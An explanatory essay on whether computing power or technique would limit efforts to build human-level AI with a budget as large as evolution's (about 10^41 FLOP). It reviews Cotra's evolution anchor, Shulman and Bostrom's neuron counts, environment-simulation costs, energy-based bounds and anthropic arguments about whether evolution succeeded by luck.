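# Compute or Technique: What Would Limit AI Given as Much Computation as Evolution Used

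## The question and the terms it needs

Natural selection produced the human brain without a designer, acting on animals with nervous systems for less than a billion years. Several writers have tried to express the information processing this involved as a number of computer operations. The figure in common use, from a 2020 report by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, is about 10^41. Some forecasters reason that, since this much computation was once enough to produce human intelligence, a shortage of computing power could not be the reason if people had as much and still failed to build human-level artificial intelligence (AI).

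Suppose a laboratory one day has 10^41 operations available and still fails to build human-level AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people in virtually every intellectual domain. The most obvious explanation is that it doesn't know what to run on its machines. But it might also need more computation, for either of two reasons. The figure of 10^41 might leave out work that nature did, in which case the laboratory has less computation than evolution had. Or life on Earth might have been lucky, in which case the laboratory would need a great many attempts to get one success.

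### Operations, budgets and techniques

Writers on the subject count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s measures a machine's speed, as the number of these steps it performs each second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The training compute of an AI model is the total number of operations used to train it, excluding those used to run it afterwards.

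Most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. If every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, 10^25 to 10^26 operations would take them around a billion years, according to *Keep the Future Human* (2023). An evolution-scale budget, meaning an amount of computation comparable to what evolution used to produce human brains, is about fifteen orders of magnitude larger than that number of operations. Cotra's use of that budget is called the "evolution anchor". She treated it mainly as an upper bound on the training compute needed for transformative AI, which is AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

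Technique covers the rest of what goes into making a system: the learning or search algorithm, the architecture (how the parts of the model connect), and the design of the tasks and environments in which it trains. More technique can make up for less compute, and vice versa. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) explains this tradeoff in terms of assumptions, which it defines as modelling choices that narrow the range of states a simulation can reach. A designer who makes few assumptions is less likely to exclude the states that contain intelligence, but needs more compute to search the larger space. Forecasters sometimes combine the two inputs into "effective compute", the physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms.

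Known methods are techniques that people can use at a given date without further discoveries. Cotra's framework, for example, as the research group Epoch AI summarises it, starts from the question of how much compute transformative AI would take with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. A system arises de novo, or from scratch, if it becomes intelligent without learning from the text, behaviour or brains of beings that are already intelligent. Evolution had to work de novo because there were no intelligent beings to copy.

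### Two ways of searching

An evolutionary algorithm imitates natural selection. Suppose the goal is to make a simulated four-legged robot walk, and 500 numbers determine how it moves its legs. The algorithm starts with a population of 1,000 candidates, each a list of 500 random numbers. It runs every candidate in the simulator and scores it with a fitness function, in this case the distance the robot covers before it falls over. It discards the 900 worst and refills the population with altered copies of the other 100, changing a few numbers at random and often splicing together the lists of two parents. It then repeats the process, perhaps for thousands of generations. Nobody needs to know why one candidate walks further than another. The total computation is roughly the population size, times the number of generations, times the computation needed to score one candidate. Scoring typically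 takes the most computation, as Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. A robot's gait takes seconds to test, whereas testing intelligence would plausibly require simulating a brain as it develops, learns and thinks.

Developers train nearly all current AI models by gradient descent, which improves a single candidate instead of selecting among many. A model has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its error on a training example measures how far its output was from the right one. For each parameter, the algorithm uses calculus to find the slope of the error, which is how fast the error would rise or fall if that parameter alone increased slightly. It then moves all the parameters at once, each by a small step in the direction that lowers the error. For example, if a model has one parameter w, its error is (w − 3)^2 and w starts at 0, the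 slope is −6. Moving w by one tenth of the slope, in the opposite direction, brings it to 0.6 and cuts the error from 9 to 5.76. Further steps bring w ever closer to 3. In a language model, the error measures how badly the model predicted the next piece of a text, and the same kind of step adjusts billions of parameters or more.

### What it means for an input to bind

In the mathematics of optimisation, a constraint binds if loosening it would allow a better result. An input such as compute or technique is the binding constraint if more of it would change the outcome and more of the others would not. A workshop with ten bicycle frames and six wheels can build three bicycles. A hundred more frames would not let it build a fourth, but two more wheels would. Wheels are the binding constraint until the workshop has two for every frame.

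Not all inputs combine in this way. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes researchers and the computers that test their ideas much as one might describe the workshop: each input is "only as useful as the other allows". But the equation Tadepalli uses, from a model by Ryan Greenblatt, makes software progress proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Ten times the compute, with the same researchers, then yields about 2.8 times the progress. More of either input always helps, so neither binds in the strict sense. Anyone who claims that technique alone would limit a laboratory with an evolution-scale compute budget is assuming that AI at that point resembles the bicycle workshop.

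Whether compute is the limit also depends on the method the laboratory uses. A faster machine would not improve a program that already plays perfect noughts and crosses. But every increase in compute might help a faithful simulation of a living planet, because it would allow more reruns, and each rerun is another chance for intelligence to appear.

### The argument in three premises

The inference from evolution to AI needs three premises:

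1. Evolution produced human intelligence with a finite, countable amount of computation.
2. It did not need extraordinary luck to do so.
3. A budget that sufficed for evolution suffices for methods that people know or can find.

If all three premises hold, a laboratory with as much computation as evolution used has enough, and if the laboratory still fails, it has not yet found or applied the right method. If premise 1 fails because the count is too low, or premise 2 fails because Earth was a rare success, compute may still be the limit.

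Premises 1 and 2 alone establish much less than the conclusion. If an onlooker sees a stranger open a safe in two minutes, the onlooker learns that some sequence of turns of the dial can open it in that time. If the stranger then opens ten more safes as quickly, luck is no longer a credible explanation, but the onlooker still cannot open one. Similarly, the first two premises prove that some procedure turns the counted amount of computation into human intelligence with a reasonable chance of success. The only procedure they identify is the history of life on Earth, including the environment in which life evolved. They leave open whether anyone could write that procedure as a program, and whether any other procedure would work with the same amount of computation.

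Premise 2 needs its own defence because of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only outcomes that produce observers have anyone to observe them. Even a complete defence of premise 2 would not help settle the dispute about technique, which is about premise 3.

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments that handle this step differently. In the "argument from evolutionary algorithms", engineers run an evolutionary algorithm on computers fast enough to repeat the selection that occurred in natural history. They need no theory of intelligence, but they do need a workable fitness function and an enormous amount of computation. In the "argument from problem difficulty", evolution's success is evidence that algorithms for intelligence are not too hard to find, so engineers will probably find one in their own way. This argument assumes that a problem that was not hard for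 evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers either. Shulman and Bostrom observe that support for this assumption has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. They add that someone with enough confidence in engineers would not need evolution as evidence, since engineers that clever could also solve problems too hard for blind selection.

On his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky says he thinks compute may become extremely plentiful this century, and that if algorithms and training processes then became the new bottlenecks, there would likely be powerful incentives, and several decades, to resolve them. This forecast about researchers and money gives reasonable outside support for the words "can find" in premise 3, but a count of evolution's operations does not help confirm it. The forecast also does not support the stronger reading of the premise, that methods people already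 know would be enough.

### From Moravec to Chalmers

People disagreed about whether hardware or technique limits AI before anyone had estimated how many operations evolution used. Turing (1950) thought that making a machine converse like a person was "mainly" a problem of programming, and that computers probably did not need to be any faster. He proposed to program something like a child's mind and then educate it, trying one "child machine" after another. In his comparison with evolution, the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to that structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. Turing hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

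Hans Moravec, then a student at Stanford, took the opposite view, that engineers lacked computing power. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) argued that intelligence had evolved separately in vertebrates and in molluscs such as the octopus, and that these examples should give engineers great confidence, much as birds and bats had shown before the aeroplane that flight was possible. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly." He modelled the brain as 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off every thousandth of a second, and concluded that it processed about a million times as much information per second as his laboratory's PDP-10 computer. He expected the gap to close at reasonable cost in about ten years. This million-fold gap is based on the speed of one working brain, not on the far larger total computation that evolution used to produce brains.

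John McCarthy, who directed the Stanford laboratory, answered Moravec within weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He granted that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known and merely too slow to run. McCarthy replied that, by Moravec's own estimates, a PDP-10 should fully process a picture of a million points in 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, and that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If speed were all that was missing, a slow demonstration should have been possible already. The same test applies to any claim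 that compute is the only limit, provided the slow version would finish in a practical amount of time, which a run of 10^41 operations would not.

An estimate of the computation needed to simulate the whole of evolution appeared in the 1990s. Clark (1997), in *Genius Dogs*, reposted to a mailing list his own message of December 1995 about a plan by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. The plan was to fill a simulated world with very simple programs, make them solve problems to get food, and let the better solvers leave more descendants. Drexler had reportedly calculated that simulating all the brains that existed before humanity, back to the Cambrian explosion 570 million years ago, would take 10^38 machine instructions, which a factory-sized nanocomputer could perform in about two years. Clark warned that he had this second hand and that the calculations were "informal and unpublished".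 Hal Finney (1997) objected that brains become intelligent only through the challenges of an environment, so the simulation would also need bodies and surroundings, which would take many orders of magnitude more computation. The following summer, another member of the list guessed that evolving a superintelligence would take at least 10^50 operations. Clark (1998), in *The Singularity*, replied that Drexler "has calculated" the figure of 10^38, without repeating his earlier warnings.

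In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI, listed five popular proposals for building AI, the last of which was to obtain a huge amount of computing power and use it to evolve one. He complained that all five were ways to believe in building an AI without understanding how intelligence works. He wrote that evolving an AI would succeed with enough computation, though it might take a computer the size of the Moon and the simulation of a quintillion planets instead of one. He objected that people who hope for a result without insight tend to promise more than they can deliver, and that builders who do not understand their AI cannot predict that it will do anything good. One reader replied beneath the essay that some systems may be just "a mass of details", with no compact insight to find. If that reader is right, a search using a very large amount of computation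 could be a sensible response to the problem.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument formally in *The Singularity* (2010), using two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution did so, people can produce AI before long, by which he meant within centuries. He supported the second by arguing that evolution works without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should be able to do the same much faster. To answer the objection that evolution had needed enormous luck, he added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who believes in extraordinary luck has to reject the first. Chalmers did not estimate the number of operations involved. He thought the biggest bottleneck was software rather than hardware, because no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He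 still put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half. These views are compatible because his argument requires only that people can find a method, not that they already have one.

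## How much computation evolution used

Chalmers's argument works without a number, but comparing a laboratory's computing resources with evolution's requires an estimate of how much computation evolution used. The usual estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI. Cotra multiplied the time since nervous systems first appeared by the combined rate of computation of all the animals alive at a typical moment.

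### Cotra's 10^41

Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first nervous systems to when animals split off from other complex life, roughly 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

She based the rate of computation on nematodes, a phylum of tiny worms. Somewhere between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive today, and she used 10^21. She assumed that each performs about 10,000 FLOP/s because *C. elegans*, the species biologists know best, has about 7,500 synapses, or connections between neurons. That is a little over one operation per synapse per second. Together the worms perform 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds.

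Animals with large brains add less to the total than their brain size suggests. Cotra put the human brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, so seven billion people perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms. But according to Shulman and Bostrom, fewer than ten million people were alive at any time before farming, and ten million brains perform only 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the worms' total. Cotra thought the number of tiny animals had probably stayed about the same throughout, so she used a nematode as the "average ancestor". The term is loose, because her count covers the whole population on which natural selection acted, and most of the 10^21 animals alive at any moment have no human descendants.

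The least certain input is the conversion of nerve activity into floating-point operations. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* cites estimates for the human brain that range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If the figure for a nematode changed in proportion, evolution's total could be anywhere from 10^38 to almost 10^48 FLOP. Cotra uses 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, which could be too low by a larger factor than it could be too high.

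Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a different figure for the evolution anchor, 10^45 FLOP, and describes it as the number of calculations in all animal brains throughout evolutionary history. Cotra's report puts that quantity at 10^41. The forecaster Ege Erdil did arrive at 10^45, but from the Earth's energy supply. Alexander also endorses treating all animals other than nematodes as negligible, but an older count gives reason to doubt this.

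### Shulman and Bostrom's count

Shulman and Bostrom, who made their estimate eight years before Cotra, first asked which parts of natural history an engineer would have to repeat. The world contains about 5 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and similar single-celled organisms) but only about 10^19 insects, so a count of organisms depends almost entirely on whether it includes single cells. They excluded single cells because computers run on electricity, so engineers don't need to reinvent the chemistry that supplies cells with energy, even though much of natural selection may have gone into it. If the key insights for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, the relevant history covers less than a billion years. Shulman and Bostrom mention one dissenter, Eric Baum, who argued in 2004 that some of the relevant progress came earlier, in the way the genome is organised. If he is right, counts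 that start with the first neuron leave out some of the relevant evolution.

They counted neurons instead of animals, because testing a candidate for intelligence plausibly means running its brain. They deliberately overestimated by giving every insect the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, though most small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10^24 insect neurons. They then multiplied by ten to include copepods (small aquatic crustaceans), birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, for a total of 10^25.

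The computation that each neuron takes depends on how closely the simulation follows it. Shulman and Bostrom give these figures:

- about 1,000 FLOP/s for an extremely simple model of a neuron;
- 1.2 million FLOP/s for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical behaviour of the cell's membrane;
- 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that for models that divide each neuron into many compartments;
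- 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple model for methods that treat groups of neurons as single units.

The range therefore runs from about 1 to about 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. They also supposed that the engineers want to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, so the computer has to run a billion times faster than nature did. They estimated that this would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s.

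The inputs given for the published range of 10^31 to 10^44 reproduce the top but not the bottom. At 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, the product is 10^25 × 10^9 × 10^10 = 10^44. At 1 FLOP/s per neuron, it is 10^34, a thousand times the published low end. To get 10^31, each neuron would have to require only one operation every thousand seconds.

The correction strengthens another of Shulman and Bostrom's claims, that even a century of continued hardware progress would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were gaining a factor of ten about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace adds fifteen orders of magnitude, bringing the speed to 10^31 FLOP/s. That just about reaches the low end of their published range, but is a thousand times short of the corrected figure of 10^34.

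These figures are speeds, whereas Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is a total. A year has 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so a one-year run at 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s would take 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. With the extremely simple model of a neuron, it would take 3 × 10^44 FLOP. Cotra's total is just below the bottom of the corrected range.

The two counts differ for two main reasons. First, *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so 10^21 such worms have about 3 × 10^23, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's animals have 10^25. Second, 10,000 FLOP/s for a whole worm is only 33 per neuron, about a thirtieth of the figure for the simplest single-neuron model on Shulman and Bostrom's list. If all 10^25 neurons ran at the worm's rate for a billion years, the total would be 10^43 FLOP, a hundred times Cotra's. Insects, crustaceans and larger animals would supply nearly all of it. Nematodes dominate Cotra's calculation partly because she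 compared them with humans and left out insects. But nine tenths of Shulman and Bostrom's neurons come from the extra factor of ten, which they did not break down by species, and they were trying to err on the high side. One should expect a disagreement of about two orders of magnitude from inputs like these.

### The cost of a world

Both counts cover only nervous systems. In August 2022 Sempere objected, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, that neurons respond to stimuli, so computing what they do requires computing the stimuli too. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a small example because the computer has to keep track of the stones on the board as well as run the neural network. A rerun of evolution would need a world for its animals to live in. In 1997 Finney had raised the same problem about Drexler's plan.

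Sempere did not know how elaborate this world would have to be, and offered two examples. The video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Simulating a planet the size of Earth, with a complex atmosphere, might take more power than any existing supercomputer has. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to turn these examples into totals by supposing that the hardware runs for 10^16 seconds. In that time, a computer running Minecraft would perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and one of the supercomputers used to simulate the global atmosphere would perform 4 × 10^29. Both totals are negligible beside 10^41. But a Minecraft world on one computer holds only a few players and some simple creatures, and a model of the atmosphere holds no animals, so human intelligence could not evolve in either.

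Sempere also reports Misha Yagudin's way of judging how much the environment matters to the estimate. If the environment adds 10 per cent to the computation, that is within the estimate's precision. If it multiplies the computation by ten, the estimate contains a mistake, and a factor of 10^10 would be "a disaster".

In *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose argued that an estimate of evolution's computation has no reason to count neurons and ignore everything else. On this view, brain activity deserves special attention during a single lifetime because it makes the brain more capable, but evolution changes DNA. An animal's neurons affect the DNA of later generations only by helping or hindering survival and reproduction, and the same is true of its heart, its gut and the weather. Since DNA is a molecule, the blogger proposed simulating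 the whole system at the level of molecules.

The calculation uses one operation per atom per second. It assumes 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, and a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment, which makes 10^44 atoms. Over 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^60 FLOP. (The post gives 10^70, but its inputs multiply to 10^60, the figure Ahuja and Schmidt give.) Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor of 10^6 arbitrary and think one operation per atom per second is much too low. Simulations of molecules usually advance by about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds) at a time, so each atom would need at least 10^15 operations per simulated second, and the total would be at least 10^75.

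The point about DNA shows that selection acts on whole animals in their surroundings. A simulation therefore has to include surroundings, but it doesn't follow that it has to model molecules. A simulated population can inherit, vary and compete without any chemistry, as walking robots do in an evolutionary algorithm. Nobody has given a reason to think that the evolution of intelligence depended on the position of each atom in the sea.

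Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied to Sempere by working out what kind of world could be simulated within the existing budget. If neurons take 10^25 FLOP per simulated second, a further 4 × 10^24 for the environment would hardly change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5 × 10^14 square metres, this is roughly 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre. A plot of ten metres by ten would get 10^12 FLOP/s, about the power of a good graphics card, for its physics and appearance. The engineers could do better still by using a smaller planet or concentrating the computation where the animals are. Sempere was not convinced that a world divides up so neatly, since animals and objects move between plots and the whole has to stay consistent.

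Kokotajlo saw that the result is different for worms. If the computer shares the same 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s among 10^21 nematodes, each gets only a few thousand FLOP/s for everything it senses and touches. Giving each worm a modest graphics card of 10^11 FLOP/s would take 10^32 FLOP/s, or 10^48 FLOP over the whole of evolution. Kokotajlo doubted that the worms matter much and preferred to allot a graphics card to each human-sized creature. That may be right, but Cotra's entire 10^41 is computation in worms. If worms matter too little to need a detailed environment, it is hard to see why their nervous systems should determine the estimate. Kokotajlo later accepted that simulating the environment might make the true figure six orders of magnitude larger.

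Cotra considered the problem later in her report. She noted that running the environment takes almost no computation for a model that learns only from text, images or sound, and that programs that play video games used about as much computation as the games themselves. She therefore expected the model to account for most of the computation, even in a rich simulated world, though she was less sure of this. Her point is about training AI models in general, and repeating natural history, with 10^21 animals interacting at once, is a harder case.

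Shulman and Bostrom had given the most direct reply ten years before Sempere's post. They agreed that evolution had a physically realistic world "for free" and that simulating one down to the microscopic level would take far too much computation. But they thought it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one most like nature. A natural environment rewards such traits as fast reflexes and sharp eyesight. An artificial one could reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving, and AI programs already operated in very abstract settings, such as simple games and the symbolic worlds of theorem-provers. Testing an animal might even take less computation than its brain performs over its natural life, if the test could measure the animal's competence without running its brain for that long.

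This is a plausible view of what engineers could do, and experiments with simulated worlds bear on it. But it changes the argument from evolution. The evolution anchor is attractive because it rests on something that happened, and the Earth's history doesn't guarantee that a world that takes less computation to simulate would also produce human intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt ran into this problem when they spent about fifteen hours looking for the least detailed world that might still do so. They could not find a principled way to decide how fine-grained it should be, how much of the Earth's surface it should include or which stretches of history it could skip, and they concluded that the exercise was self-defeating.

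Whether 10^41 is enough computation to repeat evolution depends on the environment. The figure is too low if it must also cover the real environment, and nobody knows by how much. It may be enough, or far more than enough, if an artificial environment can be used instead, but the evidence for that has to come from what people know about designing environments, which is a matter of technique.

### Estimates from the Earth's energy

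Another approach uses energy instead of counting animals. Computation takes energy, and life on Earth has had a limited supply. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil used this to set an upper limit on the computation that evolution could have done. The method relies on Landauer's principle, the result in physics that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin.

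Ahuja and Schmidt set out the steps. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules of energy from the Sun each year and radiates about as much back into space. At 3 kelvin, the temperature of deep space, erasing a bit costs at least 3 × 10^-23 joules, so a year's energy could pay for about 10^47 erasures. Erdil then made four reductions:

- a floating-point operation probably takes evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures;
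- real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy than the theoretical minimum;
- most of the Earth's energy plays no part in evolution, which removes another factor of 100 to 1,000;
- the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which raises the minimum energy a hundredfold.

The reductions multiply to a factor of between 10^10 and 10^13, which leaves 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

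Erdil intended this as a loose bound because a loose bound is easier to defend than a tight one when nobody understands the process very well. Its advantage over a count of neurons is that it should cover information processing anywhere in living things, including inside cells. But it limits only what nature computed. As Ahuja and Schmidt observe, simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself, so the Earth's whole energy supply might not be enough to simulate the Earth. The gap between 10^45 and 10^60 illustrates this, since both figures describe the same planet over the same period. A computer simulating atoms has to calculate where each one goes next, a step that real atoms don't need in order to move.

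Ahuja and Schmidt thought that Landauer's principle, even after Erdil's reductions, overestimated how much computation nature could have done. They used the efficiency of the human body instead, assuming that a typical joule of sunlight produces less computation than a joule of human food. One version divides the energy in a person's daily diet by the brain's output in FLOP and gives an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP for evolution as a whole. The other uses only the energy that the brain consumes and gives 6 × 10^40. Their best guesses are far lower, about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

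These upper bounds are close to Cotra's estimate only because of an adjustment that affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. A human brain uses about 20 watts. At 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. If all the energy that the Earth took in over a billion years had produced computation at that rate, the total would be 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times Ahuja and Schmidt's figure. The version based on diet differs by a similar factor. Ahuja and Schmidt must therefore have either made a large reduction for energy that did no computing or assumed a much slower brain.

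A reduction of that size is reasonable, because plants capture roughly a thousandth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, animals eat a fraction of what plants produce, and nervous tissue uses a fraction of what animals eat. But each of these fractions is uncertain, so 2 × 10^40 is neither a firm ceiling nor independent confirmation of 10^41.

The energy method works better as a rough check on Cotra's rate. At the efficiency of a human brain, 10^25 FLOP/s would take 200 gigawatts. Plants capture about 130,000 gigawatts, so nervous systems would need less than a five-hundredth of that. A worm is probably much less efficient than a human brain, but plants capture enough energy to allow for this, so the world's animals could have had enough energy for the computation that Cotra attributes to them.

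### Whether anyone could reach the budget

At Cotra's rate, the animal kingdom performs 10^26 FLOP in ten seconds, which equals Kaplan's upper limit for training most Claude models of 2026. Ahuja and Schmidt made a similar comparison with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. They found it hard to take the anchor's enormous numbers seriously when AI had come so far with so little computation. However, GPT-4 learned from human writing, which evolution could not do. Even if the largest training run of 2026 used 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times Kaplan's figure, an evolution-scale budget would be ten trillion times larger.

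Energy gives a better sense of the distance than money does. The H100, an Nvidia chip that many laboratories have used to train models, draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. That is 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Its successor, the B200, uses about 0.45 picojoules. Chips rarely run at full speed during training, and memory, networks and cooling also use power, so one picojoule per operation is a reasonable round estimate for a whole system.

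At that rate, 10^41 operations take 10^29 joules. The world generates about 1.1 × 10^20 joules of electricity a year, so supplying this much would take about 900 million years, longer than animals have existed. All the sunlight that reaches the Earth would supply it in about 18,000 years. The table applies the same conversion to the other estimates, using the upper bounds for Ahuja and Schmidt and the corrected totals for Shulman and Bostrom.

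| Estimate | What it covers | Total FLOP | Years of all the sunlight reaching Earth, at one picojoule per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, from diet | Earth's energy, at the efficiency of the human body | 2 × 10^40 | 3,600 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, from brain energy | Earth's energy, at the efficiency of the human brain | 6 × 10^40 | 11,000 |
| Cotra | nervous systems, with nematodes as the typical animal | 10^41 | 18,000 |
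| Shulman and Bostrom, low end | nervous systems, in groups of neurons | 3 × 10^41 | 57,000 |
| Erdil | Earth's energy, from Landauer's principle | 10^45 | 180 million |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | nervous systems, with each neuron in great detail | 3 × 10^51 | 6 × 10^14 |
| Meandering Moose | atoms of living things and their surroundings | 10^60 | 2 × 10^23 |

The smaller budgets are physically possible. The Sun gives off 10^29 joules in less than five minutes, though nearly all of it misses the Earth. Chips could also become much more efficient. A computer as efficient as the human brain would need one-fiftieth of the energy that today's systems use, if Cotra's estimate of the brain's speed is right. If each operation took 100 to 1,000 bit erasures at room temperature and the machine reached Landauer's limit, 10^41 operations would take as much energy as the sunlight that reaches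 the Earth in two to twenty days. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use even less. By contrast, 10^60 operations at one picojoule each would take more energy than eight thousand stars like the Sun give off in their lifetimes.

Time is a separate obstacle, because generations must be simulated in order, however many machines are available. Shulman and Bostrom imagined simulating a billion years of evolution in one year. A neuron's signal lasts about a thousandth of a second, so the computer would have to simulate it in a trillionth of a second. A two-gigahertz processor takes five hundred times that long to complete one clock cycle. At a more realistic thousand times natural speed, the run would take a million years. Engineers could shorten it by simulating briefer lives and fewer generations, but they would again be relying on a process that differs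 from the one that produced humans.

In Cotra's forecast, a laboratory that had the equivalent of evolution's 10^41 operations this century would have got there largely through better technique, rather than by performing that many physical operations. She estimates that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. As *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* summarises her assumptions, the price of computation falls by a factor of at most a million, and spending on a single project levels off at 1 per cent of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States. If GDP grows by 3 per cent a year, that is about two trillion dollars in 2100, which would buy roughly 10^35 operations. Cotra allowed better algorithms to reduce the requirement by up to five of the remaining six orders of magnitude, which brings the effective budget close to 10^41. This is why, in her forecast, the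 chance that a project can afford the evolution anchor's requirement levels off at about one half by the end of the century.

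## Whether evolution succeeded by luck

The estimates so far cover one history of the Earth, which is a sensible budget only if a rerun would probably produce intelligence too. This is the second premise of the argument. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two scenarios. In "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence.

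Evolution's success on Earth is not evidence of whether that success was likely or lucky. Anyone who can ask the question must live on a planet where evolution succeeded, no matter how many other planets it failed on. Similarly, you can't tell from a winning lottery ticket whether the odds were one in ten or one in ten million.

If one Earth in N succeeds, engineers who rerun the planet's history from the beginning need N attempts on average, and therefore N times the computation of one history. When N is large, N attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 3N attempts give 95 per cent. If one history takes 10^41 FLOP and N is 1,000, the expected total is 10^44 FLOP, which is still within the range of estimates for a single history. Under Hard Intelligence, N is 10^1000 and the total is 10^1041 FLOP, more than any conceivable hardware could perform.

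### What follows from existing at all

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence, and Shulman and Bostrom compare the two leading rules. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from their reference class, which might be all evolved intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, other things equal, people should treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses that imply many observers exist.

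Suppose the universe has 1,000 planets with life, and two theories about them seem equally plausible. On theory A, intelligence evolves on 100 of the planets, and on theory B it evolves on one. Every intelligent species has the same population. Someone now takes into account that they exist, on a planet where intelligence evolved. Under SSA, each theory keeps a probability of one half, because every observer lives on such a planet whichever theory is true. Under SIA, theory A becomes 100 times as likely as theory B because it has 100 times as many observers, so its probability rises to 99 per cent. Theory A implies ten Earth histories per success and theory B implies 1,000, so the expected number of histories per success is 505 under SSA and about 20 under SIA.

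SIA therefore supports premise 2 with almost no evidence from biology, because it multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence by about 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who accepts SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false, even if all other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one. Many people take this as a reason to reject SIA. SIA also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if there was any chance of that to begin with.

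Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a method that avoids this confidence. They calculate the probability that a particular observer exists and that a random draw from all observers would pick that one. A larger population makes that observer more likely to exist but less likely to be drawn, and the two effects cancel. If there are N suitable planets and each has a probability p of producing observers, the result is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the probability that any observers exist. This is close to 1 unless p is below about 1/N. A person's existence is therefore evidence only against values of p so low that there would probably be no observers at all.

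That is a weak limit. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that humanity is not alone in the observable universe if the odds of intelligent life arising on a habitable planet are better than one in 10^24. With about that many planets, the result from Brewer and colleagues would be consistent with evolution needing up to 10^24 histories, or 10^65 FLOP. The result would exclude Hard Intelligence only if the universe doesn't extend vastly beyond the part visible from Earth, and nobody knows whether it does.

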